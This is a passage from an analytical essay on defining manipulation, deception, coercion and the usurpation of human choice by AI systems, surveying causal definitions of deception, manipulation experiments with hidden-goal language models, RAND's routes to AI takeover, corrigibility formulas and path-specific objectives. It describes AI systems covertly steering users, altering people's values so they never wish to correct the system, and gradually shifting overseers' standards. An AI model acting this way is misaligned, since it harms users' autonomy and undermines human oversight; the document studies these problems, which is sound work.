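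A formula can use any of these baselines, but someone has to choose one first. The choice of baseline matters for the worker whose town has only one employer left after a flood. If she has no claim to anything better, the employer's low wage is a poor offer, but if she is entitled to a fair wage, the same offer starts to look like a threat to withhold it. Philosophers still disagree about whether wage offers can coerce.

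The philosopher Allen Wood defined coercion as limiting a person's acceptable choices to a single option, with no mention of threats. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, use his definition and point out that coercion leaves the victim's ability to reason intact. It even depends on that ability, because she sees that only one option is acceptable and sensibly takes it. The adviser who lets offers A and C lapse coerces the client by Wood's definition if she can't afford to be out of work, but not by Nozick's, because he never proposes anything to her. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a search engine could similarly coerce users who have nowhere else to look, by hiding results to suit its own objectives.

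That stretches the word, because someone who hears a threat knows who is forcing her and can resent it, resist it or call the police. A client whose offers vanish before she sees them doesn't know she has anything to resist. It is clearer to call this control of the options and keep it separate. Measures of choice capture this loss, but they don't distinguish it from the same loss caused by a flood.

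### A false belief that the deceiver does not share

The liar leaves every offer open and threatens nothing. In 2023, Ward and three other co-authors defined what he does in terms of causal models. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
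2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

The first condition uses the familiar test of intent, that S would have been content with another policy if T's decision had been guaranteed. Belief is also defined by behaviour, so neither test requires looking inside an agent. T believes φ if she acts as she would after observing that φ is true, and would have acted differently after observing that it is false.

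The paper's example is a small war game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only he knows which. He can stand his ground or retreat. An attacker sees what he does and then decides whether to attack, which she wants to do only if he is weak. The defender gets 2 if she doesn't attack, and another 1 for standing when strong or retreating when weak. Suppose she attacks only when he retreats. A weak defender then gets 1 if he retreats and 2 if he stands, so he stands, and she holds back because nine defenders in ten are strong.

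When the defender is weak, all three conditions hold. The attacker acts as she would if she had seen that he was strong, so she believes something false. He doesn't believe it himself. He also intends her to hold back, because he would retreat and get 3 if she were certain to hold back anyway.

The liar in case 2 also meets the conditions. The client turns down firm A, but would have taken its offer if she had observed that the firm was sound. Firm A is sound, and the liar knows it. He wouldn't have spoken if she had been certain to take B. The honest adviser doesn't deceive her, however large his commission, because firm A is in trouble. An adviser who repeats a false rumour in good faith doesn't deceive her either, because he believes it too. The second and third conditions therefore distinguish honest advice from a lie, which intent alone couldn't do.

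The definition may include too much, because its first condition concerns T's decision and not her belief. Suppose the honest adviser wants her to take B and talks her out of A by telling her the truth. She has always wrongly assumed that firm B has a nursery, and would take C if she knew it had none. The adviser knows it has none. All three conditions now hold, so under the definition he deceives her about the nursery, although he neither mentioned it nor gave her the idea. Some philosophers might agree that he does. Philosophers dispute whether a deceiver has to create a false belief or can merely prevent a true one, according to James Mahon's survey for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008).

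Sahbane and colleagues also used the definition to train simulated agents. In one game, S sees a number (0, 1 or 2) and reports a number to T, who bets on what S saw. S normally gains when T bets correctly, but one time in ten S gains more if T bets on a particular wrong number. The researchers first tried an existing method that prevents deception by removing all of S's influence on T during training. S then had no reason to report any particular number, so T had no information and neither learned to play. Their own method left the influence in place and rejected any policy that met the definition of deception in some possible situation. S learned to report the truth. The game is very simple, with one move each, and checking every possible situation would soon become impractical in a larger one. Still, the result shows that a definition of deception can let a designer prevent lying without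 also blocking honest reports, which the existing method failed to do.

### Why selected truths are harder to catch

The adviser who selects truths to steer the client also meets the three conditions. The client falsely concludes that firm A is in trouble, and the adviser knows that it isn't and spoke in order to make her take B. Joseph Ellin would agree that this is deception because, according to *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, he counts misleading true statements as deception, along with deliberate withholding that leads someone to a false conclusion. *Lying, deception, and related concepts* treats partial truths and withholding information as separate topics from lying, and describes deception, roughly, as intentionally causing false beliefs.

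Someone checking the adviser could easily miss the deception. If she tests only what he told the client, she will find that a lawsuit exists and that the finance director has left. He never stated the false proposition, "firm A is in trouble", so she has to think of testing it herself. Her causal model also has to include the new investor, or she will draw the same wrong conclusion as the client.

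Establishing his intention is harder too. Telling the truth takes the liar no more effort than lying, so if the client were certain to take B, he would have no reason to prefer the lie. But leaving out the investor shortens the conversation. Suppose the selective version takes the adviser 1 unit of effort and the full story takes 2, and he earns 10 when she takes B. If she were certain to take B, the selective version would be worth 9 to him and the full story 8. He would still choose the selective version, so he doesn't count as intending her decision if the alternative is telling her everything, but he does if the alternative is saying nothing, which would be worth 10. Whoever applies the definition therefore has to decide what he should have done instead.

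### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of *manipulation*, which need not involve any false belief. They point out that someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can tell him about real crashes. Philosophers have proposed several definitions of manipulation, and each has a counterexample.

The selective adviser manipulates his client without bypassing the client's reason, contrary to one account of manipulation. He needs the client to reason well, because a client who couldn't connect a departing finance director with money trouble would still take A. Bypassing reason isn't sufficient for manipulation either. Carroll and colleagues give the example of showing people graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which adds no new information but isn't clearly manipulative.

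Robert Noggle described manipulation as trickery. The manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions violate norms that he himself accepts, for instance by making her more afraid than he thinks the danger warrants. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account and says it avoids counterexamples that defeated several rivals, but argues that it fails too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists ways a man might get a friend to do what he wants, and some need no trick, such as nagging her until she gives in or making it clear that he will sulk and withdraw his friendship if she refuses. The account also has the odd implication that a mother who makes her son feel guilty about moving abroad isn't manipulating him if she really believes he ought to feel guilty.

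A third account treats manipulation as a kind of pressure, which fits nagging and sulking. But Irving can also make Tonya doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. This is *gaslighting*, and it need not involve pressure, since he can do it gently and seem concerned. The liar doesn't press the client either. Defining manipulation as trickery or pressure would cover all these examples, and the definition would be exact enough if both of those terms were defined exactly. But we would be admitting that one word covers two different things.

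### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues argued that notions of manipulation by AI systems draw on four features and asked how researchers might measure each one, but they didn't add another definition.

A system has an *incentive* to influence someone if doing so increases its reward in training. In a causal diagram, this appears as a path from its action to its reward that runs through the person. For an adviser on commission, the path is

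advice → her belief → her choice → his commission

Once somebody has drawn the diagram, a computer can check for such a path by following the arrows. This makes incentive the easiest of the four to measure, although drawing the diagram is difficult. A system can manipulate without an incentive, since a language model can learn manipulation by imitating its training text. Many useful systems also have such an incentive. A program that picks the next exercise for a mathematics student, for example, is useful only if it changes what the student believes, and it is rewarded for doing so.

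*Intent* separates a system that influences people systematically from one that does so by accident. Carroll and colleagues found no consensus on how to measure it. They thought the interventions of Kenton's team might help, since a system that adapts its behaviour to keep its influence over someone probably isn't influencing her by accident.

*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. Researchers can ask her, but she may be mistaken, and being asked may prompt her to say she noticed something. They can also test how well she understands the system, but that is only a proxy for her awareness. Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably requires covertness. They call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and accepts it, and coercion if she knows about it but doesn't accept it. By that rule Irving coerces Tonya when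 he nags her, but "coercion" is too strong a word, since she can tell him to go home. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) more loosely treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation that sometimes backfires.

*Harm* is easy to calculate for an imaginary client whose utilities we know. In case 3 firm A is safe, so a job there is worth 10 to her, and the adviser has left her 4 worse off with a job worth 6. The honest adviser has left her 1 better off, because with an even chance of failure A was worth only 5. For real people, someone first has to decide what would have happened without the influence. Carroll and colleagues ask what the absence of a social media feed would mean. It could mean random posts, the latest posts first, a competitor's feed or no platform at all. Then someone has to decide which changes in a person's opinions are bad for her, which will be politically contentious.

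Harm is also a poor guide to usurpation. If firm A unexpectedly collapses a month later, the lie will have benefited the client, but the liar still took over her choice.

### A working definition in use

Researchers have run large experiments on manipulation without an agreed definition of it. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, define it as influencing someone's decisions by deliberately circumventing or weakening her capacity to reason. They distinguish harm in the process, which manipulation always involves, from harm in the outcome, which it may not cause. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, prohibits such techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

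The Google DeepMind team ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum of money between a stable fund and a risky one, or compared two invented food supplements. They first marked their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third of them then read cards that favoured one side. The others chatted for at least five turns with the language model Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them in one direction. In half of these chats, the team instructed the model to use particular manipulative techniques. In the other half, the team gave it only the goal and told it not to invent information or deceive anyone.

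Afterwards, participants marked their view again and had the chance to act on it. In the policy experiments, for example, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. They learned at the end that the petitions and groups were fictitious.

The researchers measured the process only in the policy chats. They used another language model to check for eight cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. At least one cue appeared in 30.3 per cent of the tested model's responses when it had explicit instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it had only the hidden goal.

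The effect on participants followed a different pattern. In the policy experiments, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards and led more people to agree to sign, with no significant difference between the two versions. In finance, both versions again did better than the cards, and the explicit instructions helped only in strengthening views people already leaned towards. In health, the explicitly instructed model reversed more opinions than either alternative, but the model with only a hidden goal was worse than the cards at strengthening existing views. People in India responded differently from people in Britain and the United States on most measures. Participants were less likely to move in the model's direction after it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so after the model disparaged some group of people.

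Akbulut and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure the use of manipulative cues separately from their success. This follows from the results, but the results don't show whether the definition is right, because the experiment measured belief change of every kind, which is why they call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy". A participant who bought more of the stable fund after hearing a sound argument counts the same as one whom the model frightened into buying more. The comparison with cards also can't separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of having a conversation. To separate them, the experiment would have needed a model that argued openly for the same conclusion and gave both sides.

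The model with only a hidden goal is close to the adviser in case 3. It was told to promote one side, and its instructions ruled out lies but not omissions. More than nine in ten of its responses contained none of the eight cues, which don't include selecting facts. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) instead defines manipulation by AI as covertly steering someone's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from her. By that definition, every one of those chats was an attempt at manipulation. The same conversations therefore count as mostly innocent or entirely manipulative depending on the definition, and we couldn't tell which definition is right by collecting more data about how far participants moved.

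A smaller experiment found a similar gap between technique and effect. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask the language model GPT-4o for everyday advice, including career advice. Some versions of the model had a hidden aim, either harmful or benign. Scores from four existing methods for detecting manipulative or persuasive language didn't correlate with how far people's beliefs moved. Language models asked to predict the movement directly did better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5.

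*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* builds on this work and uses the shift in belief to test whether an interface that exposes manipulation can counter its effects. This measure is reasonable when the experimenters already know which conversations are manipulative. It wouldn't work as a definition of manipulation, because the honest adviser, the liar and the selective truth-teller would all shift the client's estimate of firm A's chances by the same 30 points.

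### Who can settle a group's decision

People also lose choices they make together. The decisive coalitions that Moon and Boudreaux count come from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a choice by agreeing, whatever everyone else does. It is *minimal* if removing any single member would leave it no longer decisive.

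Suppose the partners of firm B, Ruth, Omar and Lin, decide by majority vote whom to hire. Any two of them can decide the matter, so the minimal coalitions are Ruth and Omar, Ruth and Lin, and Omar and Lin. Moon and Boudreaux's three measures are the distribution of decisive power, the size of the minimal coalitions and their composition. Here decisive power is evenly distributed, since each partner belongs to two of the three coalitions. Each coalition has two members, both human.

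Moon and Boudreaux describe three routes by which people lose decisions to AI. In one, *human disenfranchisement*, fewer people take part. Suppose software takes over Lin's work and she loses her vote. The remaining partners, Ruth and Omar, agree that Ruth will decide whenever they differ. Ruth is now decisive alone, so the minimal size has fallen from two to one.

In *AI enfranchisement*, AI systems join the groups that decide. If a program takes over Lin's vote, power is still evenly distributed and the minimal size is still two. Only the composition of the minimal coalitions changes. Of the three, only Ruth and Omar's is still entirely human, and if another program takes over Omar's vote, no entirely human coalition is left among them. If the two programs are copies that always vote alike, Ruth can never outvote them, even though she still belongs to two of the three minimal coalitions.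 The coalitions depend only on the voting rule, so anyone using these measures also needs to check whether the votes are independent.

The last route, *AI agenda control*, resembles case 4. The partners keep their votes, but a program chooses which two of a hundred applicants they see. Any two partners can still decide which of those two to hire, but even all three together can't hire any of the other 98. To detect the change, an observer has to count coalitions for all hundred applicants, not only the two on the shortlist. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the most subtle of the three routes, because people never learn about the options the system excluded.

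The formal end state is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. If the program sends the partners only one name each time and they have to hire somebody, the program alone is that coalition. Ruth was also such a coalition when she had the final say, so the end state doesn't necessarily mean that machines are in charge. It can also be temporary, since Ruth could give Lin her vote back. Boudreaux expects a loss to AI to be irreversible for reasons outside the definition: the systems might not return the power, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing the systems from so many institutions would be costly. He suggests watching trends such as how often people override an AI's recommendation and how much time they have to decide. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess the effects of new models.

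The three routes don't include deceiving the voters. A program that lies to Ruth and Omar about an applicant can determine whom they hire without casting a vote, hiding a name or changing any of the three measures.

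## Taking over a choice by changing what the person wants

The adviser in case 5 spends months changing what the client wants from work. He tells no lies, makes no threats and leaves all three offers open. When she takes B instead of A, she loses 2 by her old wants but gains 0.4 by her new ones.

A useful definition of usurpation has to separate the changes to a person's wants that leave her later choices her own from those that don't. If usurpation means getting someone to act against the wants she has when she chooses, the definition misses the adviser, along with anyone else who gets a person to act by first changing what she wants. If it means changing her wants at all, it covers the adviser, but it also covers a music teacher who teaches a bored boy to love Bach.

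A machine with one fixed goal wouldn't have this difficulty. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes imagines a machine that wants only paperclips and would resist any change to that goal, because a machine with other goals would make fewer paperclips. But people are still finding out what they want, and they welcome some of the influences that help them do so.

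Most proposed criteria come from researchers who want machines to be able to talk to people without manipulating them. A good criterion should prohibit case 5, or at least provide a reason for allowing it, and it should permit the honest advice in case 1.

### What she would have wanted otherwise

Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose building AI systems whose overriding objective is to empower particular people to guide, correct and control them. AI safety researchers call such a system *corrigible*. A system could evade the purpose of this objective by changing what those people want, so that they never wish to correct it. In 2024 Max Harms therefore proposed a formula with two factors:

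corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀))

Here π is the system's policy, π₀ is the policy of doing nothing, and V is what the person values. The second factor compares what she would probably value under π with what she would probably value under π₀. It is 1 if the two are the same and falls towards 0 as they diverge. Harms suggested e^(−D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

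Suppose that, left alone, the client has a 20 per cent chance of coming to care more about regular hours than about ambitious projects, and the adviser raises this to 80 per cent. Then D = 0.8 ln 4 − 0.2 ln 4 = 0.83, and the factor is 0.44, so changing what she wants cuts the adviser's score by more than half. Harms multiplied the factors instead of adding them because he didn't know how much empowerment should make up for a given change in values.

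Harms uses "empowerment" to mean an increase in *power*, his measure of how much a person gains because her actions express her own values. His example is a queen who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50, and who orders her favourite nine times in ten. If her servants bring what she orders 70 per cent of the time, her dinners are worth 44.5 on average. If her orders reflected random tastes instead of her own, they would be worth 13.3. The difference, 31.2, is her power over dinner. With perfectly reliable servants, it rises to 56.7. If the servants instead read her face and bring her favourite regardless of what she orders, her power falls to 0, because her orders no longer make a difference.

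Harms later gave up this measure after finding a serious flaw. Because the formula subtracts the value of one imagined outcome from that of another, a system can score well by making the subtracted outcome terrible. Servants who could see the queen's real tastes would score best by obeying orders that didn't match her tastes and bringing something nearly everyone hates when an order did match. Since queens usually order what they like, she would get the hated food almost every night.

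The comparison with the baseline doesn't depend on that measure of power, but Harms admitted that it would discourage even a conversation about the history of philosophy. Byrnes objected that plain facts can change what a person wants. For example, the honest adviser's client wanted to join firm A, but after hearing the truth she wants to join B.

Harms replied that only basic values count, not plans. He divides the mind into a part that models the world and a part that judges how good outcomes would be. When he learned that an accident had closed the road home, he took another route, but his values stayed the same. A system may therefore tell him that a shop is closed, but may not tell him harrowing stories about pigs to make him care more about them. Byrnes conceded that he might have overstated his objection, though he still doesn't know how to give the kind of machine he studies such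 an abstract goal.

With Harms's restriction, the baseline gives the expected results in both adviser cases. Honest advice changes the client's estimate of firm A's chances but not her utilities, while the adviser in case 5 changes her utilities. But the music teacher is still in the wrong by this baseline, and the restriction can be hard to apply, as the example of the pigs shows. A man who has always hated cruelty may give up bacon when he learns how some farms keep pigs, without changing his basic values. Another man may hear the same facts and care about pigs for the first time. Someone who sees only that both have stopped buying bacon can't tell which one has changed his values.

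One reader of Harms's proposal pointed out that the baseline also prevents a system from protecting people. If a cult would have recruited the client in the system's absence, keeping her out of it moves her values away from the baseline. Harms agreed and added that the system might even manipulate her on the cult's behalf. He suggested comparing her values only with what they would be if the system paused for a moment, which would allow it to protect her when she asks.

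However, such a short comparison barely penalises slow changes. Suppose the adviser raises the client's chance of preferring regular hours from 20 to 80 per cent over 60 conversations, one percentage point at a time, and each conversation has its own baseline. The factor never falls below 0.999, and the product of all 60 factors is 0.99, compared with 0.44 if he makes the whole change at once. The adviser in case 5 takes months, so he would lose almost nothing.

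### No stake in what she decides

Another criterion allows the adviser to influence the client as long as he doesn't aim at any particular result. He gives her relevant information and has no preference about what she ends up wanting. Byrnes thinks this idea fits our intuitions well.

The behavioural test for intent can check whether an adviser is taking over a choice in this way. We suppose that what the person will end up wanting is already guaranteed, and ask whether the adviser would then act differently. In case 5 he would skip months of effort if she were sure to come round to regular hours anyway, so he fails. In case 1 an adviser who cares only that she knows the truth about firm A would speak in any event, so he passes. An honest adviser on commission fails even if he uses the same words. This seems unfair, since his client is no worse off, but there is a practical reason to be wary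 of him, because he may stop being honest when the truth favours firm A.

Byrnes objects that nobody can explain a difficult idea well without caring whether the listener understands it. A good tutor notices where his student is confused and tries another example. He is trying to change what she believes, and because her wants depend partly on her beliefs, he also influences what she wants. Byrnes thinks people will need machines that explain unfamiliar and important truths, including truths about the risks of AI, and a machine that did not aim to affect what people believe would do this badly.

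One of Byrnes's readers replied that a machine could aim for people to understand the evidence and arguments fully, without aiming for them to reach a particular conclusion. A tutor meets this standard if he is as satisfied with a student who states the argument accurately and rejects it as with one who accepts it. This answers most of the objection, because people can understand an argument without accepting it, and examiners regularly test whether students understand an argument without testing whether they agree with it.

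But explanations that produce equal understanding can still lead to different choices. A patient may understand a risk equally well from the survival rate or the death rate, yet be more willing to have the operation after hearing the survival rate. A surgeon who even slightly prefers one option can present the figure that favours it without reducing the patient's understanding. The criterion therefore also needs a rule for choosing between equally clear explanations, such as giving both figures.

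Another reader pointed out that a sincere believer in a conspiracy theory may resemble the good tutor, since he too wants people to understand something he considers important and may have no other motive. Someone can have no stake in another person's decision and still be wrong, so this criterion can't replace a standard of accuracy.

An adviser may also have no preference about her job and still want something else from her. Harms makes this point about a machine designed to be indifferent to whether people switch it off. It could still manipulate people into seeing it as an ally, because their trust would help it achieve its other aims. Similarly, an adviser who doesn't care which offer she accepts might want her to feel unable to decide without him. To rule this out, the criterion would have to cover everything she might come to want or believe, including her opinion of him. But it would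 then also rule out parents deliberately teaching their children to care about honesty.

### Removing the reward for changing her wants

A designer may be able to remove an adviser's reason for changing his client's wants without making him indifferent to her choice. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, showed how to tell from a causal diagram which variables an agent could have an incentive to observe and which to control. A designer can check, for example, whether a program that sorts job applications might have an incentive to use the applicants' ethnicity. Different training methods can produce different diagrams, so the designer can look for a method whose diagram contains no dangerous incentives.

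The path from an adviser's advice to his commission can run through his client's beliefs, but it can also run through her wants:

advice → her wants → her choice → commission

Sebastian Farquhar and his co-authors proposed a way to block this path while leaving the one through her beliefs open, in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). The designer first picks out the variables that the agent should not use as a means to its ends, in this case the client's wants. The agent then gets credit only for effects that don't pass through them. In symbols, the score of an action *a* is

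score(*a*) = E[r(*a*, W(*a*₀))]

where r is the reward and W(*a*₀) is what she would want if the agent took some harmless default action *a*₀. The formula lets the action have all its usual effects except those that depend on a change in her wants.

Suppose the adviser earns 10 if she takes B, and changing her wants takes time and trouble equivalent to losing 2. Ordinarily he would make 8 by changing them and nothing by staying silent. His path-specific score instead depends on what she would choose with her old wants. A would still be worth 8 to her and B 6, so she would take A and he would earn no commission. He would score −2, so he does better to stay silent. Honest advice about firm A works through her beliefs, so he keeps the full reward for it. The advice lowers A's value to her to 5, so she takes B even with her old wants, and he scores 10. Under this criterion, he can still gain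 from honest advice, as in case 1, but has no motive to change her wants, as in case 5.

It is also fairer to teachers than the no-intervention baseline. The boy may come to love Bach through his lessons, and the teacher does nothing wrong as long as the teacher's reward doesn't depend on that change. But a teacher whose explicit aim is to pass on a love of music would get no credit for succeeding.

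The method's main weakness is that one party can change another's wants without any incentive to do so. For example, a music service might narrow a listener's taste as a side effect of recommending songs that are easy to find. The method doesn't penalise this, because it removes only the reward for the change. In the method's defence, accidental influences often push people in many directions, while an adviser with a motive keeps pushing in the same one. But a side effect can be just as consistent if the service makes the same kind of recommendation every day.

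The designer also has to separate wants from beliefs and choose the default action. If only her wants are protected, an adviser who lies about firm A still earns the full commission, because the lie influences her through her beliefs, just as honest advice does. If her beliefs are protected too, an honest adviser no longer gets credit for warning her. Sahbane and colleagues ran into this problem when they removed all of one agent's influence on another and its reports became useless. One solution is to protect her wants with a path-specific objective and her beliefs with a separate definition of deception.

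### Keeping the influence small

Changing a person's goals may affect everything she does afterwards, so some researchers hope that a general penalty for large effects would discourage manipulation without having to define it. Byrnes objects that good advice can have large effects too. A doctor who truthfully tells a patient that her headaches come from a tumour changes her life. In cases 1 and 5 the client takes B instead of A, so a penalty based on that outcome treats the two advisers alike.

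*Attainable utility preservation*, a method developed by Alexander Turner and colleagues, instead penalises a system for changing its own ability to achieve a range of other goals. It would penalise an adviser who makes his client willing to do whatever he says, because he becomes better able to get many things he might want. But it would also penalise an adviser who earns a client's trust through ten years of honesty, for the same reason. Byrnes's more basic objection is that such methods treat people's decisions as if they had no causes.

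A reader of Harms's work suggested allowing a system as much influence as is normal for its task. If someone asks the system to teach her philosophy, it shouldn't try to leave all her opinions unchanged, but it also shouldn't change them much more than an ordinary course would. This treats teachers more sensibly and would rule out extreme methods. Harms found the idea promising but worried that a system could misuse the influence it is allowed, for example by accepting resources from a propagandist in return for giving people the values he favours.

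Case 5 also raises the question of whether the limit should apply to each conversation or to all of them together. Each of the adviser's conversations may be no more persuasive than a chat with a colleague, and only the months of conversations taken together are unusual. A limit on single conversations would allow the adviser in case 5 as well as honest advice.

In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew used a simulation to argue that very small influences can accumulate. A learning program repeatedly recommends actions from a set of four options. It uses *temporal-difference learning*, a standard method that improves an estimate of value by comparing it with the reward that follows and the next estimate. The values of the options drift at random, and the program's influence on them is 1/200 the size of this drift. Yet over 10,000 steps, the choices narrow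 to a single option.

No people took part, so the result shows only what follows from the model's assumptions. One assumption is that the influence has a consistent direction. Random steps mostly cancel out, so the typical distance a value moves grows only with the square root of the number of steps. After 10,000 steps, that distance is about 100 step lengths. A push of 1/200 of a step length at each step, always in the same direction, moves the value 50 step lengths in that time and matches the random drift only after 40,000 steps.

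A constant push would therefore have a large effect by the end of the simulation, but it wouldn't by itself guarantee a collapse. Feedback makes a collapse much more likely. If recommending an option raises its value, and a higher value leads the program to recommend it again, a small early lead can keep growing.

The result also depends on how strongly anything pulls the values back. Suppose each step also moved a value 1 per cent of the way back to its starting point. The constant push would then never move a value more than half a step, while random drift would typically move it about seven steps, so the influence would be too small to notice. Boredom, friends and competing advisers might pull real people back like this. Mitelut and his co-authors argue that people lack biological and psychological mechanisms to protect them from losing agency. A simulation without such a mechanism shows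 what could happen if they are right, but it is not evidence that they are right.

### Which wants should a helper satisfy?

Even an adviser with no commission, who only wants the client to be satisfied, faces a problem if his help can change what satisfies her. Micah Carroll, who had worked on the 2023 study of manipulation, examined this problem with other co-authors in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They extended the Markov decision process, in which rewards are normally fixed, to a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*. It adds a set Θ of possible sets of wants. Each member θ of Θ has its own reward function,

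R_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′)

which scores the step from state *s* to state *s*′ by action *a*. A person's θ can change over time, and the system's actions can influence how it changes. The same event can therefore be good by the wants she had last year and bad by the wants she has now.

The paper compares eight notions of how a system could act well in such a setting. An example shows how they differ. If a devoted helper leaves his client alone, she keeps her old wants and takes job A, which is worth 8 a year to her. If he changes her wants, she takes job B, which is worth 6 a year by her old wants and 9 by her new ones. The table ignores the time it takes to change her wants.

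| Notion | How the helper judges what happens | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By her wants at each moment | Changes her, since 9 is more than 8 |
| Final reward | By the wants she ends up with | Changes her, for the same reason |
| Initial reward | By the wants she started with | Leaves her alone, since 8 is more than 6 |
| Natural shifts reward | By the wants she would have had without him | Leaves her alone, if she would have kept her old wants |
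| Constrained real-time reward | By her wants at each moment, but he must let them develop as they would have without him | Leaves her alone |
| Myopic reward | By the next step only | Leaves her alone, if changing her takes longer than that |
| Privileged reward | By one set of wants that somebody has picked as the right one | Depends on which set |
| ParetoUD | He acts only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of wants in Θ | Leaves her alone, since her old wants rank B below A |

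The real-time and final notions reward the helper for making her easier to please. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* found that existing AI training methods may systematically encourage questionable influence on people whose wants can change. For example, a program that learns from users' approval at the end of a conversation can score well by changing what they approve of.

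The notions under which the helper leaves her alone in this example have other problems. Under the initial notion, the helper would serve what she wanted at twenty, even if she had changed her mind by herself. Under natural shifts, it would serve the wants she would have developed without it, even if they would have come from a cult. Under the constrained notion, a teacher could not pass on a love of music, and a myopic helper couldn't plan a course of study.

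ParetoUD can rule out honest advice. In case 1, the client is better off because she hears the truth and takes B. But suppose Θ also includes the wants of someone who values a lasting job at A at 14. With an even chance of failure, A is worth 7 by those wants and B only 6. Sending her to B is then worse by those wants, so ParetoUD requires the helper to say nothing. If Θ contained only the client's actual wants, the rule would allow him to speak. Most of the other notions also allow the advice, because it gets her a better job without changing her wants.

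The paper concluded that all eight notions may either fail to prevent unwanted influence or be too cautious to be practical. It said the trade-offs "seem inherent to choosing any objective". The same difficulty recurs for quite different reasons, which suggests that a small adjustment to one of the notions is unlikely to remove it. However, a comparison of eight proposals can't prove that no better one exists.

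### Leaving the line to human judgement

If no formula works, a machine might learn from people which kinds of influence they find acceptable. Byrnes regards this as giving up on a true name for manipulation, but that needn't count against the approach, since juries decide without a formula whether someone acted reasonably. Most people would approve of the advice in case 1, and many would condemn the adviser in case 5 if they knew he was working on commission.

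Byrnes raises two problems. First, people tend to call an influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't. Books on winning people over, for example, promise to teach influence, and few have "manipulate" in the title. The more serious problem is that influence can change people's judgement itself. A machine that had another goal as well could gradually shift people's standards until they approved of what it was doing, and it could describe every step as helpful counsel.

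One of his readers thought people could manage this risk by telling the machine not to do anything they would consider manipulative, and to report borderline cases for them to decide. For example, a machine with a bias toward pink ponies would have to disclose that it keeps describing futures with ponies attractively, and its users could tell it to stop. The reader argued that if an honest machine still persuaded them to want ponies, they would probably be happy with the result.

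Another reader answered that such a machine would look for methods its users wouldn't object to and for ways to keep them from asking awkward questions. The users might approve of every step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. The defence works if avoiding manipulation is one of the machine's goals, but if it is only a constraint on the machine's search for ponies, the machine has a reason to look for gaps in its users' standards.

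It therefore matters when people make the judgement. Byrnes notes that they should ideally make it beforehand, since a brainwashed person may be delighted to have been brainwashed. One of his readers proposed doing this with the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's *reflection principle*. In its original form, the principle concerns beliefs:

P(*X* | P_later(*X*) = *p*) = *p*

If a person supposes that she will later give *X* a probability of *p*, she should give it that probability now. The principle has exceptions. For example, someone who expects to be drunk tonight has no reason to adopt now the opinion she will have then of her driving. The reader called a change of opinion *legitimate* if the person would defer to the new opinion in this way, and extended the idea to wants. Many people refuse to try heroin even though they expect that they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't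 regard that future want as a good guide to what they should do now.

The test gives plausible results for both advisers. Before hearing anything about firm A, the client would agree that she should take B if she learned that A had only an even chance of lasting. She would probably not agree that she should take B if a paid adviser spent months making her care less about ambitious projects. Unlike the no-intervention baseline, the test allows the boy to accept a love of Bach in advance, provided he trusts the way he would acquire it.

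The person has to judge the method as well as the result. Harms imagines wanting on Monday to become someone who wants to exercise on Tuesday, but not trusting a machine to rearrange his neurons to do it. People can also judge wrongly in advance. Some agree to therapy and later conclude that the therapist manipulated them. Others would reject a change that they would have been right to accept. For example, a girl whose family has taught her that education is not for women might refuse to let a school change her mind. The reader who proposed the test admitted that what makes a change legitimate is still an open question.

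According to another of Byrnes's readers, the Alignment Research Center sketched a rule that considers every action a machine could take and the future version of the person that would result from each. All these versions get truthful answers about what happened, and the machine takes an action only if they approve of it on the whole. Suppose the adviser could stay silent, warn the client honestly, lie to her or spend months changing her wants. The client whose wants he changed might approve of that, but the other three versions of her probably wouldn't, so the rule would forbid it. If firm A really is in trouble, all four might approve of the honest warning.

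This makes it harder for the adviser to win approval by changing the person who gives it. But someone has to decide how much weight to give each possible future. If the adviser has one way to stay silent and a hundred slightly different ways to change what the client wants, the changed versions of her will outvote the unchanged one unless all hundred count as one.

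## Arguments that the concept of agency cannot be made exact

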